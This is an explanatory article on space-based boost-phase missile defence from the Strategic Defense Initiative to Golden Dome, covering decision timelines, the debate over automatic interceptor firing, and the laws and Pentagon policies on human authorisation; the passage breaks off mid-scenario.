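# Automatic firing in space-based missile defence when there is little time to decide

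## How a space-based missile defence works and who may order it to fire

A space-based missile defence is a fleet of armed satellites that would destroy long-range missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. The United States has set out to build one twice, first under the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan started in March 1983, and now under Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. No country is publicly known to have one in service.

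A space-based missile defence uses interceptors, small rockets that wait in orbit and destroy missiles by flying into them. A long-range missile's engines burn for only two to five minutes, and the defence spends part of that time detecting the launch. This leaves a person or machine two or three minutes at most, and often much less, to decide whether to fire. People have argued since the 1980s about how this affects human control. Some think the lack of time means that machines will make the decision, and that this is dangerous. Others think commanders can keep control of the decision by setting beforehand the conditions under which the defence may fire. Still others see little harm in automatic firing if the weapon can only stop an attack.

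### The flight of a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile carries one or more nuclear warheads 5,500 kilometres or more in roughly half an hour. Engineers divide the flight into three phases. The durations below come from *The Golden Dome Proposal*, a seminar by the physicist Lamb (2026). Lamb also chaired the American Physical Society's study of missile defence, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025).

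During the boost phase, the missile's engines burn as it climbs and accelerates. Lamb gives about three minutes as the typical length, within a range of two to five. The length depends on the missile, and above all on its fuel. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Russia's liquid-fuelled SS-18 burns for 245 to 264 seconds and its solid-fuelled Topol for about 186.

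During the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the missile's engines are off and its released warheads coast through space. America's existing defence against long-range missiles uses ground-based interceptors to attack the warheads in this phase. Its main difficulty is decoys. With no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and a sensor may be unable to tell them apart.

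The terminal phase is the last half-minute or so, when the warhead falls back through the atmosphere. Air drag strips away the light decoys, but by then a defender can protect only the area near its interceptors.

Defenders want to hit missiles in the boost phase because this avoids the decoy problem. The missile is still one large object with all its warheads and decoys on board, and its exhaust plume is very bright in infrared light. A single hit on an SS-18 at this stage could stop ten warheads. Once the engines stop, the bright plume disappears and a small manoeuvring stage, called the bus, starts to release warheads and decoys one by one.

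Stein and colleagues describe two ways in which a late hit can go wrong. If the bus has already released some of its warheads, those carry on to their targets. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, assumed that a hit still helps up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, but noted that most missiles begin releasing objects before then. A hit on the booster may also leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and could explode in another country along the route. To keep it away from friendly territory, the interceptor usually has to strike several seconds, or several tens of seconds, before the engines stop. Burn time therefore sets the practical deadline, and a defender cannot count on the extra 100 seconds.

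An interceptor must be close to reach a missile in time, and ships and ground bases cannot get close to launch sites deep inside Russia or China. Satellites can pass over these sites, but a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and is within reach of any one site for only a few minutes of that time. A defence therefore needs a constellation, a set of satellites large enough to keep enough interceptors within reach at every moment. Most estimates of its size run to thousands of satellites.

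### From plume to impact

Public descriptions of how such a defence would fire agree on the outline. According to Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work*, satellites would sense a launch and pass on the missile's path, and an interceptor would get a message to fire. In more detail, the sequence has six steps.

1. A satellite with an infrared sensor sees the plume. Cloud can hide the first part of the climb, and studies often assume that the missile has to reach about seven kilometres before the satellite detects it.
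2. Software confirms that the hot spot is a rocket and not some other source of heat.
3. Software follows the rocket over several observations and estimates its path. The estimate is rough, because a rocket under power can still turn or shut down early. The general direction shows well before the target does.
4. Software computes a firing solution, the aim that an interceptor needs before anyone can usefully fire it, and picks an interceptor that can get there.
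5. Someone or something gives permission.
6. The interceptor leaves its satellite, lights its own engine and steers itself into the missile.

The software that handles the middle steps of this list is usually called battle management. It tracks targets, assigns interceptors and passes on orders to fire. This is fairly simple with one missile. In a salvo, when several missiles are launched at nearly the same time, the software has to match many interceptors to many targets while the match keeps changing, and no human staff could do the calculations by hand. The dispute is about the fifth step, and nobody in it proposes that people take over these calculations.

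Stein and colleagues call the time between the missile's launch and the ignition of the interceptor's engine the release time. It includes decision time, the extra time for judging whether to fire once the software has a first estimate of the missile's path. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk in the American Physical Society's meeting archive, gives rough figures for both. Even an automatic system could probably not fire until 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled missile lifts off, and it would usually need another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket is a long-range missile on an attacking path. At an interceptor speed of four kilometres a second, which Stein and colleagues consider feasible, each second of waiting shortens the distance the interceptor can cover before the missile's engines stop by about four kilometres.

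### Where a person can decide

Permission is fifth in the list, but a person could give it days earlier or give it by not objecting. A human decision could come at any of four points, which differ mainly in what the person knows at the time.

| Form of control | When the person acts | What the person knows | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming: putting the defence into a state in which it is permitted to fire | Before any launch, perhaps in a crisis | The political situation | The defence stays safe |
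| Advance authorisation: permission to fire under stated conditions | Before any launch | The conditions, and how well the system did in tests | The defence has no permission to fire |
| Approval of each shot | After the firing solution, before release | What the sensors have gathered about this launch | No interceptor leaves |
| Power to stop | From the first alarm until release, or until impact if the interceptor can take an order to break off | The same, while the clock runs | The interceptor goes |

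The last column matters because the effect of hesitation depends on the officer's role. An officer who must approve a shot and one who may stop it can have the same console, display and number of seconds, but if both hesitate, the weapon fires only in the second case.

These forms can be combined. A president might approve a rule in advance, such as "fire on any launch from these areas that heads north", then arm the defence at the start of a crisis and still leave a duty officer with a switch to halt it. Or the defence might stay armed for years under a rule that few people in office remember approving.

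Writers on automated weapons usually use three terms to describe human control over firing. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each firing, on the loop if the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if no person can act in time. In automatic firing, the defence fires as soon as set conditions are met, and nobody decides about that particular launch. This is how a system fires when humans are out of the loop. It also happens with a human on the loop whenever the supervisor does not react before the interceptor launches, so in a fast engagement the supervisor described in a system's manual may have no chance to intervene.

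The three phrases describe one shot and leave out arming and advance authorisation. Suppose a defence fires within seconds under a rule that a president approved and armed that morning. A critic will say that humans were out of the loop, since nobody looked at the launch, while a defender of the system will say that the president commanded it. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement since the 1980s comes from people using the word "control" for different rows of the table.

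Outsiders can say little about which office would hold each power in Golden Dome. The Pentagon has not published the system's design, and Space Systems Command's official announcement of the interceptor contracts, *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, ends by ruling out further information on security grounds. It does state that interceptors and tracking satellites "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with the speed of modern missiles. This could mean better tracking or a machine that gives permission to fire, and the announcement does not specify which.

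### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to Brilliant Pebbles

The idea of space-based missile defence predates Reagan's presidency. Stein and colleagues trace it to 1961, when the US Air Force set up a project called BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept) to compete with a ground-based Army system. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only small, fixed, land-based defences against long-range missiles and prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based ones.

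Reagan reopened the question of missile defence in a televised speech in March 1983. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, funded work on lasers, particle beams and ground-based interceptors as well as weapons in orbit. In the early plans for space-based interceptors, some satellites would detect launches and direct others that carried the weapons.

Brilliant Pebbles did away with that division. Each pebble was to be a single interceptor inside its own small satellite, which the designers called a life jacket, with sensors that could detect a launch without help. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* called the concept one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs and included it as the orbiting layer of the first system the Pentagon hoped to deploy. Two groups of outside advisers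 had reviewed it and found no technical "showstoppers", though they asked for improvements. In his covering letter, the Secretary of Defense promised lower costs as well as "increased survivability through proliferation and enhanced availability through autonomy".

In Brilliant Pebbles, autonomy probably meant first that a pebble could keep working after an enemy had destroyed the satellites or radio links around it. That is different from permission to fire, since a pebble could in principle wait for a coded order from the ground before doing anything. But a weapon that can find, follow and chase a target without outside help is also technically able to fire on its own. After Brilliant Pebbles, only the rules people chose to impose, if any, would prevent such a weapon from firing automatically when it detected a target.

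The hardware lagged behind the concept. Most of the studies assumed an interceptor that could reach six kilometres a second, but a failed test in 1992 was meant to try out one that could reach only two. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and the Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and concentrated on ground-based interceptors for the midcourse phase.

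### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025 revived plans for orbiting weapons. It called for a defence against missile attack by any adversary, large or small, and its minimum requirements included "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". Launching satellites had become far cheaper since 1990, which removed one of the old objections. Stein and colleagues regard the weapon now being considered as largely the same as Brilliant Pebbles.

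In late 2025 and early 2026 the Space Force signed 20 prototype agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, with 12 companies. Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion to 12 Companies for Space-Based Interceptor Work* (2026) lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and SpaceX alongside small firms such as Turion Space. The companies are competing for prizes at four milestones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced in August that all 12 had passed the first. Its ground tests varied by company and included moving data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. For the second milestone, with flight tests from 2027, a company must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is less demanding than hitting an accelerating missile. Production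 contracts would come later, and only if Guetlein's office judges the system feasible.

The software is being developed separately. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes the programme's first two large tests, one in June at White Sands, New Mexico, as trials of command-and-control software and new links between sensors and weapons, which cover the second to fifth steps of the firing sequence. Officials have praised the results but given almost no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person approved the simulated shots.

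Guetlein's office wants a first capability in the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035. The first capability would use mostly existing equipment and give priority to defending against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on national leaders. The Space Force has also promised to demonstrate an orbiting interceptor by 2028, but a full constellation, if one is built at all, would seem to come later.

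Funding is the more immediate problem. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the Pentagon asked for only $398 million for Golden Dome in the ordinary 2027 budget and left another $17.1 billion to a special budget bill. The Republican Senate majority leader had signalled in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. In November, Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding instead. They also demanded an independent cost estimate, because the Pentagon's figure and the Congressional Budget Office's differ by about a trillion dollars. The government is currently running on stopgap funding, and the White House has asked Congress to let it spend $5 billion more on Golden Dome under that arrangement, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026). Guetlein warned in August that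 the programme was at risk, but his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the office was not worried. Both can be right, because money from 2025 keeps the present contracts going, while the larger tests planned for the coming year depend on funds that Congress has yet to approve.

The United States is no longer the only country working on space-based missile defence. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story of 4 December, reported that a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile in flight in late October, the first publicly known attempt of its kind. Reuters could not establish whether it hit. A day later Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had fired a weapon from orbit and described it as a payload for air and missile defence.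 But he said that China had used a ground launch to mask the test. Altman's *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (2026) points out that this leaves it unclear whether the missile was the target or only the cover.

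## The view that short warning forces automatic firing and makes it dangerous

Critics of space-based missile defence have argued since the early 1980s that a boost-phase defence leaves no time for a human decision, and that a machine deciding alone could start a nuclear war by mistake. The table lists each step of their argument with the question that needs answering to judge whether that step holds.

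| Step in the argument | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The defence works only if an interceptor leaves within about a minute of the launch | How many seconds are there, and what would a pause for a human decision cost? |
| Nobody can reach and brief a president in that time | How many seconds are there? |
| So a machine decides | What can a person add in a few seconds? |
| The machine will sometimes be wrong | How often would an automatic system fire at something that is not an attack? |
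| A wrong firing in a crisis could start the war that the system was built to prevent | What would a mistaken firing do, and what would it show an opponent? |
| The pressure grows, because opponents build faster-burning missiles and the defender cuts the human part further | Does a defence give national leaders more time or less? |

### From a short boost phase to a machine's decision

The claim about one minute comes from subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the missile's burn time. An interceptor flying at four kilometres a second needs 125 seconds to reach a meeting point 500 kilometres away. A Topol burns for about 186 seconds, so the interceptor has to leave within 61 seconds of the launch, and in practice sooner, because it also takes time to reach full speed. A defender with more satellites would usually have an interceptor closer than 500 kilometres and could wait longer,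 so the deadline depends partly on how much the defender can spend. Critics reply that the defender would soon run out of money, since every second of waiting adds to the number of satellites needed in an already huge constellation.

Detecting the missile and estimating its path take up most of that minute. In the time left, an officer would have to reach the president, explain what the satellites have seen, get an answer and pass it on. Critics think this is impossible, and people who want presidents to authorise firing in advance argue from much the same belief.

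Short warning does not obviously mean that a machine must decide, since a duty officer could still approve the shot or the president could have authorised it in advance. Critics answer that an officer with a few seconds would know only what the software had concluded, and so could approve the shot but not judge it independently. They also say that a rule written beforehand cannot account for the unusual features of a particular launch. They are therefore claiming that nobody who understands the political situation assesses the particular launch, which is easier to defend than the claim that humans have no control at all.

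*Nuclear War and Computer Generated Nuclear Alerts*, a 1985 article in BYU Studies, gave an extreme version of this view. It predicted a time when there would be "barely enough time for the computer to notify the human government" of what it had chosen to do. This description fits a boost-phase defence better than it fits nuclear command in general, the article's subject, where a missile's half-hour flight still leaves leaders some minutes.

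### The Senate hearing of April 1984

Reagan announced the programme before anyone had settled such questions. According to Lakoff and York's *A Shield in Space?* (1989), he did so without consulting his cabinet or having specialists in defence technology and strategy review it first. York, a critic of the programme, had been the Pentagon's director of defence research under President Eisenhower.

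On 25 April 1984, about a year after Reagan's speech, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Robert Cooper and other administration witnesses about strategic defence. Cooper was director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) reports that Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how long the United States would have, in the first minutes of an apparent Soviet attack, to decide whether to fire weapons in space at it, and whether the president could realistically be notified and make an informed decision.

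Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When the senators persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you".

Cooper had a point. The programme was still research and had no settled design, so nobody could have said how many seconds a commander would get. Roland adds that Cooper privately opposed the programme and doubted that it could work, but tried to support it at the hearing out of duty. His bad temper is therefore weak evidence of what the Pentagon intended. But anyone designing such a system would have to answer the senators' question, and the senators left the hearing more worried than before.

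### The computer scientists

The exchange also alarmed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members were already worried about another of Cooper's projects, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for research on artificial intelligence and faster computers whose intended military uses included battle management. The project was to receive about a billion dollars of new money. It had a similar name to the missile defence programme and started in the same year, and many people thought it was a way to hide part of the cost of missile defence. Roland concludes that the connection was never what the critics feared.

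Severo Ornstein and the AI researcher Terry Winograd argued that computers were unreliable and unpredictable, and that putting them in control of nuclear weapons would risk disaster. Critics at the time often said that a software bug could launch nuclear weapons and begin a world war. This claim treats firing an interceptor and launching a nuclear weapon as the same decision. The interceptors that the United States is now developing carry no nuclear warhead, so a program that fired one by mistake would not be launching a nuclear attack. The mistake could lead to nuclear war only if someone on the other side reacted to it.

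Other computer scientists focused on whether anyone could trust the software. In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Lin (1985) warned that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible to develop. David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel that year, made the best-known argument of this kind. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, an online collection of essays from the period, Jacky recalls a 1985 debate at MIT in which four prominent computer scientists argued over the programme's computing. The national press covered the debate.

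Much of their argument was about testing. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, asked how much a society should depend on computer decisions when critical systems can break down. Rycroft (1985), a computer consultant, had quoted an earlier version of the paper in *Star Wars*, an article for the Canadian *Peace Magazine*, for its claim that nobody can be confident in a complex system until people have tested it in actual use. For a missile defence, actual use would mean a nuclear war. Rycroft also reported an estimate by James Fletcher, who had led the programme's first big study, that adequate testing would take fifty million debugging runs.

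These objections mostly concern a defence that lets missiles through. A petition that circulated among Berkeley's computer scientists in late 1985, reproduced in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise". On technical grounds, it argued that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet first strike. Firing when there is no attack is a different failure, and engineers can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. If the software is set to require more evidence before it fires, it will make fewer mistaken shots but miss more missiles.

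The argument from testing is also weaker for mistaken firing. The Pentagon could run the complete system for years with its weapons locked and count how often it would have fired without a real target. Such a trial would be a good guide to the risk on ordinary days but a much poorer one in a crisis, when an opponent might be moving missiles, jamming satellites and launching rockets in patterns that were new to the software.

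Experts close to the Pentagon disagreed. William Perry, a future Secretary of Defense, and Duane Adams, a future acting director of DARPA, rejected the claim that nobody could write adequate software for a layered defence in an appendix to a Defense Science Board report of December 1984. Two members of the same study, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, did not think that artificial intelligence was as ready for military use as DARPA's plan suggested. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, Everett had helped to build SAGE, the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s, and both had seen very large systems go wrong. Their criticism was more about wasted effort than accidental war.

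### How a mistake could become a war

Rycroft compares the danger to 1914, when one assassination set off a series of mobilisations that led to a war few had intended. Nuclear weapons had become faster and harder to find, and military doctrine called for using them before the other side did. A government in that position might respond to an ambiguous event before working out what it was.

Rycroft's example of such a moment is an incident that Borning had described. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Russian fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time was a single massive nuclear attack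 on the Soviet Union. All four reports were wrong or had innocent explanations. Rycroft asks what would happen on a similar night if computers made the decisions.

The story shows that errors can accumulate in a crisis, and that it helps to have people with time to question them. But none of the four reports concerned a missile launch, so a boost-phase defence would have had no target. The critics' scenario requires sensors to report a launch that had not taken place, or software to mistake a harmless rocket for an attack, while both governments already expected an attack. This combination is less likely than a false alarm alone, but more likely than it sounds, because countries test missiles and put their forces on alert during crises.

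Soviet leaders raised a similar objection. In his report to the Communist Party congress in February 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev warned that if the arms race spread into space, events might stop depending on the judgement of political leaders and become captive to technology. He was speaking of the arms race as a whole, and he had an obvious interest in stopping an expensive American programme. The Soviet military was also automating part of its own nuclear command, in a system called Perimeter. But unlike the American critics, who could question their officials in the Senate as Tsongas and Biden did, Soviet leaders would have had to live under armed satellites whose software they could not inspect and whose firing rules they could not change.

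### Why critics expect the pressure to grow

A country facing a boost-phase defence can build missiles that burn faster. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists under Yevgeny Velikhov listed this among their possible responses. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuelled missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if its builders accepted 5 percent more weight. The interceptor in the earlier example, which needed 125 seconds to cover 500 kilometres, could not reach such a missile before it burned out, even if the interceptor was fired at the moment of launch.

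The defender can then add satellites, build faster interceptors, or shorten the wait before firing. Satellites are expensive, and a faster interceptor needs a much heavier rocket. Shortening the wait looks cheaper, and the pause for a human decision is an easy part to cut because removing it requires no technical breakthrough. Critics therefore expect people to lose a little more of the decision each time missiles improve, even if no government sets out to build an automatic defence.

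A system that fires sooner also acts on less evidence, which makes it easier to fool. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets (small research rockets that do not reach orbit) with boosters whose heat resembles that of a DF-31 missile. An automatic defence might waste its interceptors on them until the constellation had gaps. A defender who feared this would have a practical reason, apart from any worry about accidental war, to slow the system down or keep a person in the decision to fire. The strength of that reason depends on whether the extra seconds would let anyone tell a decoy from a missile.

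### The argument about Golden Dome

Lamb restated the critics' case in 2026 in *The "Golden Dome"*, which describes an orbiting boost-phase defence as "provocative and dangerous". In his view, a system that allowed 30 seconds to assess a launch would need "significant automation" and leave very little time for decisions, which would raise the risk of firing by mistake. His argument is more cautious than much of what critics said in the 1980s. It still holds if an officer has to approve every shot, because a rushed officer can also make mistakes.

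Stein and colleagues go further, but only for the fastest system they consider. They calculate how many satellites the United States would need if interceptors fired 15, 30 or 45 seconds after a launch. The 15-second case assumes a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system, and they write that it would leave "functionally no decision time". The defence might then attack peaceful space launches and research rockets, or fire at false signals. They object to Golden Dome mainly because it is expensive and opponents could easily defeat it, and they treat automatic firing as one drawback of trying to make it cheaper.

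The Congressional Budget Office published a cost estimate for a national missile defence in May 2026 without stating how soon after a launch it assumed the interceptors would fire. Stein and colleagues infer from their own modelling that it assumed around 15 seconds. If they are right, the estimate is for a defence with no pause for a human decision, and one with a pause would cost more. Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", but Stein and colleagues could not tell whether it would make firing faster.

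## The view that people can keep command by deciding in advance

People who run missile defence programmes accept much of the critics' argument about time, but say the important decisions can be made before the launch. Senior officials write the rules for firing while there is time to debate them, arm the defence when a crisis makes an attack plausible, and keep a way of shutting it down. In their view, when an interceptor leaves its satellite, the software is carrying out an order that an authorised person has already given.

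Soldiers would find this an ordinary idea of command. A general who orders a battery to fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line is still seen as making the decision, even though the general does not pick the aircraft. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air-defence commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers, since there might be no time to reach him. But an officer still had to judge that the bombers were there and were hostile, whereas in an automatic defence software would determine this.

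Deciding in advance has an advantage over rushed approval by an officer who can rely only on the software's conclusions. People who write the rule weeks earlier can ask engineers how the system tells a missile from a space launch, consult lawyers and allies, and test the rule on recordings of past launches. But they cannot know anything about the launch that will eventually trigger it. Advance authorisation is therefore easiest to justify when the circumstances of the launch matter least, for instance when a country has threatened to fire and has no peaceful rocket that flies a similar route. It is much harder to justify when the meaning of a launch depends on events just hours before it.

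### The plans of the 1980s

The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) describes how humans were meant to keep command of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its author, Robert Jarrell, was a defence consultant writing for a think tank that supported the programme, so this is an advocate's account of the Pentagon's plans. According to the paper, the Pentagon was designing the whole system to meet a "man-in-the-loop requirement". A human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire, and could override the computers and shut the system down.

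In the Heritage Foundation paper, the commander would only have instructed the system to begin the battle. Computers would then have chosen targets, aimed the weapons and timed their release. Today this would be described as arming the system while keeping the power to stop it. "In the loop" now implies that a person approves each shot, so a reader who takes the old phrase in its modern sense will think that the planners promised more than they did.

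In 1985 the Eastport Study Group, a panel advising the Pentagon on the programme's computing, recommended organising the software in a hierarchy modelled on military units. Small battle groups of sensors and weapons would each defend a sector, tracking missiles, firing at them, checking the results and sending only a summary to the level above. The panel's preliminary analysis suggested that even with no coordination, so that two weapons sometimes chased the same missile, the defence would need only about 20 percent more weapons.

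The panel wanted this arrangement because many small programs are easier to write and test than one enormous one. But if no central computer assigns the shots, there is no central point at which an officer could approve them one by one. People at the top would decide only whether to let the battle groups fight.

Brilliant Pebbles took the idea furthest, since each interceptor, or pebble, could have fought alone. According to the Heritage Foundation paper, each pebble would also have been equipped to receive instructions from commanders on the ground through two channels, a relay satellite and other pebbles. It could therefore have waited for a human order to begin, but would have needed no further orders after that.

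Stopping it would be harder, because the order has to reach thousands of satellites, possibly through jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions, the same conditions that made autonomy attractive. So the designers have to decide what an armed interceptor does when it loses contact. If it keeps its permission to fire, an enemy cannot disarm it by jamming, but the president may be unable to disarm it either. If the permission lapses, an enemy can easily switch off the defence by jamming. Jarrell expected a mixture of radio and laser links to make jamming very difficult, in which case the problem would seldom arise.

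The paper also proposed testing the software exhaustively on simulated attacks and observing its response, since a program cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. Such tests give the people who authorise firing in advance a basis for confidence, provided that the simulations include odd and ambiguous launches as well as the massed Soviet attack that most concerned planners at the time.

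### Guetlein's sliding scale

General Guetlein gave the current version of this view at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference on 14 September 2026. He said that Golden Dome's command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more ..." (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, 2026).

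This goes further than the plans of the 1980s in one respect. The earlier system could do nothing until someone switched it on. Guetlein describes a scale, with a person approving every shot at one end and software handling most of the process at the other. His defence could therefore respond to an unexpected missile, with a person making a decision about that missile.

It is less clear whether a defence in orbit could work under full human control. Guetlein was speaking of Golden Dome as a whole, which includes ground-based interceptors that attack in the midcourse phase and have many more minutes to act. He also said that control "can be" fully human, which is not a commitment. A surprise attack would come in peacetime, when an orbiting defence would be at its slowest setting and nobody would be ready. The Pentagon could pay for enough extra satellites to allow for the pause, accept that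 the defence may miss the first missiles, or move along the scale towards automatic firing at an early sign of trouble. The last option is cheapest, but it would make the period of full human control shorter than the word "peacetime" suggests.

Some supporters of Golden Dome doubt that people should be involved at all. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, thinks the command system must make its decisions without human input. She was talking about massed attacks and salvos of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Guetlein also expects heavy automation in those conditions, so the two may disagree only about quiet days and single missiles.

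### The 1987 statute

Congress dealt with this question in December 1987, in section 224 of that year's defence authorisation act (Public Law 100-180). A note in the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2017) gives the full text. The section forbids any federal agency to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development" of command-and-control systems that would permit a defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase to start firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". It therefore applies at the development stage, although people tend to remember it as a rule that a human must decide before a boost-phase defence fires.

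Because the section regulates development, it already applies, years before any interceptor is on duty. An agency could break it by paying for command software that can fire without the required decision, even if no officer ever used that mode. But the section does not directly regulate the people who would operate a finished system. It also covers nothing after the post-boost phase, when the bus is releasing warheads, so it does not limit automation in a defence that attacks warheads later in their flight.

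The section does not say when a person must make the decision or whether one decision can cover many launches, and it does not name the president or any other official. Having a person approve each shot would clearly comply. A defence that nobody had deliberately armed and that fired unless somebody objected would clearly violate the section, because failing to object is not an affirmative decision.

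Advance authorisation falls between these. A lawyer for the programme could argue that the officer who arms the defence makes an affirmative decision, without which the interceptors would not fire. A critic could reply that Congress singled out the boost phase because the temptation to leave people out is greatest there, and that it meant to prevent a system from shooting at launches no person has looked at. The wording slightly favours the lawyer, since Congress could easily have written "for each launch" and did not. Both readings are reasonable, though, and the section is a single sentence with no definitions or penalty.

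Section 224 is very probably still in force. It has no expiry date, and the U.S. Code has no note of its repeal. The editors add such notes when Congress repeals a provision, and the 2017 edition has them for two other sections of the same 1987 act, repealed in 1996 and 2011. The official edition that the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025 replaces the text of section 224 with a summary in the past tense. This makes the law look as if it is no longer in force, but the editors now summarise many old provisions this way.

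Congress has also had good opportunities to repeal section 224. In December 2024 it reorganised this part of the law and moved several missile defence provisions into new sections, some of which appear in the U.S. Code's *Missile defense and defeat programs*. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* list ten older missile defence provisions that Congress repealed at the same time. The notes cover changes up to a law of 18 December 2025 and record no repeal of section 224.

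An official who wanted to avoid the section might argue that it lapsed with the Strategic Defense Initiative, because its heading refers to "SDI architecture". This argument is weak because the section's text covers strategic defence in general, and courts usually give a heading less weight than the text beneath it.

The unsettled meaning could affect whether the Pentagon can lawfully fund command software for Golden Dome. Stein and colleagues infer that the Congressional Budget Office priced a defence that fires about 15 seconds after launch. If they are right, the Pentagon could lawfully fund the software for that design only if arming the system beforehand counts as the decision.

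### Pentagon policy, new proposals and promises to China

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. A constellation firing under advance authorisation fits this definition, whoever armed it. The directive permits such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a panel of senior officials reviews most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

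Some defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that provide local defence of a crewed base, ship, vehicle or aircraft under an operator's supervision, such as the rapid-firing guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The 2023 revision added weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The Pentagon might apply this addition to a satellite that defends itself. But an orbiting interceptor that protects American cities from a missile rising over Siberia is defending neither itself nor a crewed platform nearby, so it does not seem to be exempt.

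The review is a modest safeguard. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need, and the department can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress, though it would need Congress to change section 224.

A recent proposal for a stricter law would probably leave missile defence out. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended in *Hands on the Trigger* that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. With less time, the group warned, an operator may become a rubber stamp. But commanders could obtain waivers, and the proposal would exclude "time-critical defensive systems" as a category. Few defensive systems are more time-critical than one that attacks missiles in the boost phase, where waiting five seconds would reduce an interceptor's reach by about 20 kilometres.

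Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* reported that the compromise defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026 changed national policy to require "a next-generation missile defense shield", so that a future president could not cancel the programme by executive order alone. The bill became law on 18 December 2025. A little-discussed sentence from 1987, still in federal law, restricts how automatic the shield's boost-phase layer may be.

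In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not apply to interceptors that carry no nuclear warhead. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That is broad enough to include missile defence, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In its own account, China said only that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". An official who arms a constellation in advance could claim to satisfy either version.

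### Armed on Monday, fired on Wednesday

Statutes, directives and diplomatic statements all leave open whether a human has decided to fire when an official arms a weapon in advance and it later fires automatically. Suppose that on Monday, during a crisis with North Korea, an authorised official arms an orbiting defence under a rule that it may fire on any long-range missile that leaves North Korea in the general direction of North America. On Wednesday it fires within seconds of a launch that no person has looked at.

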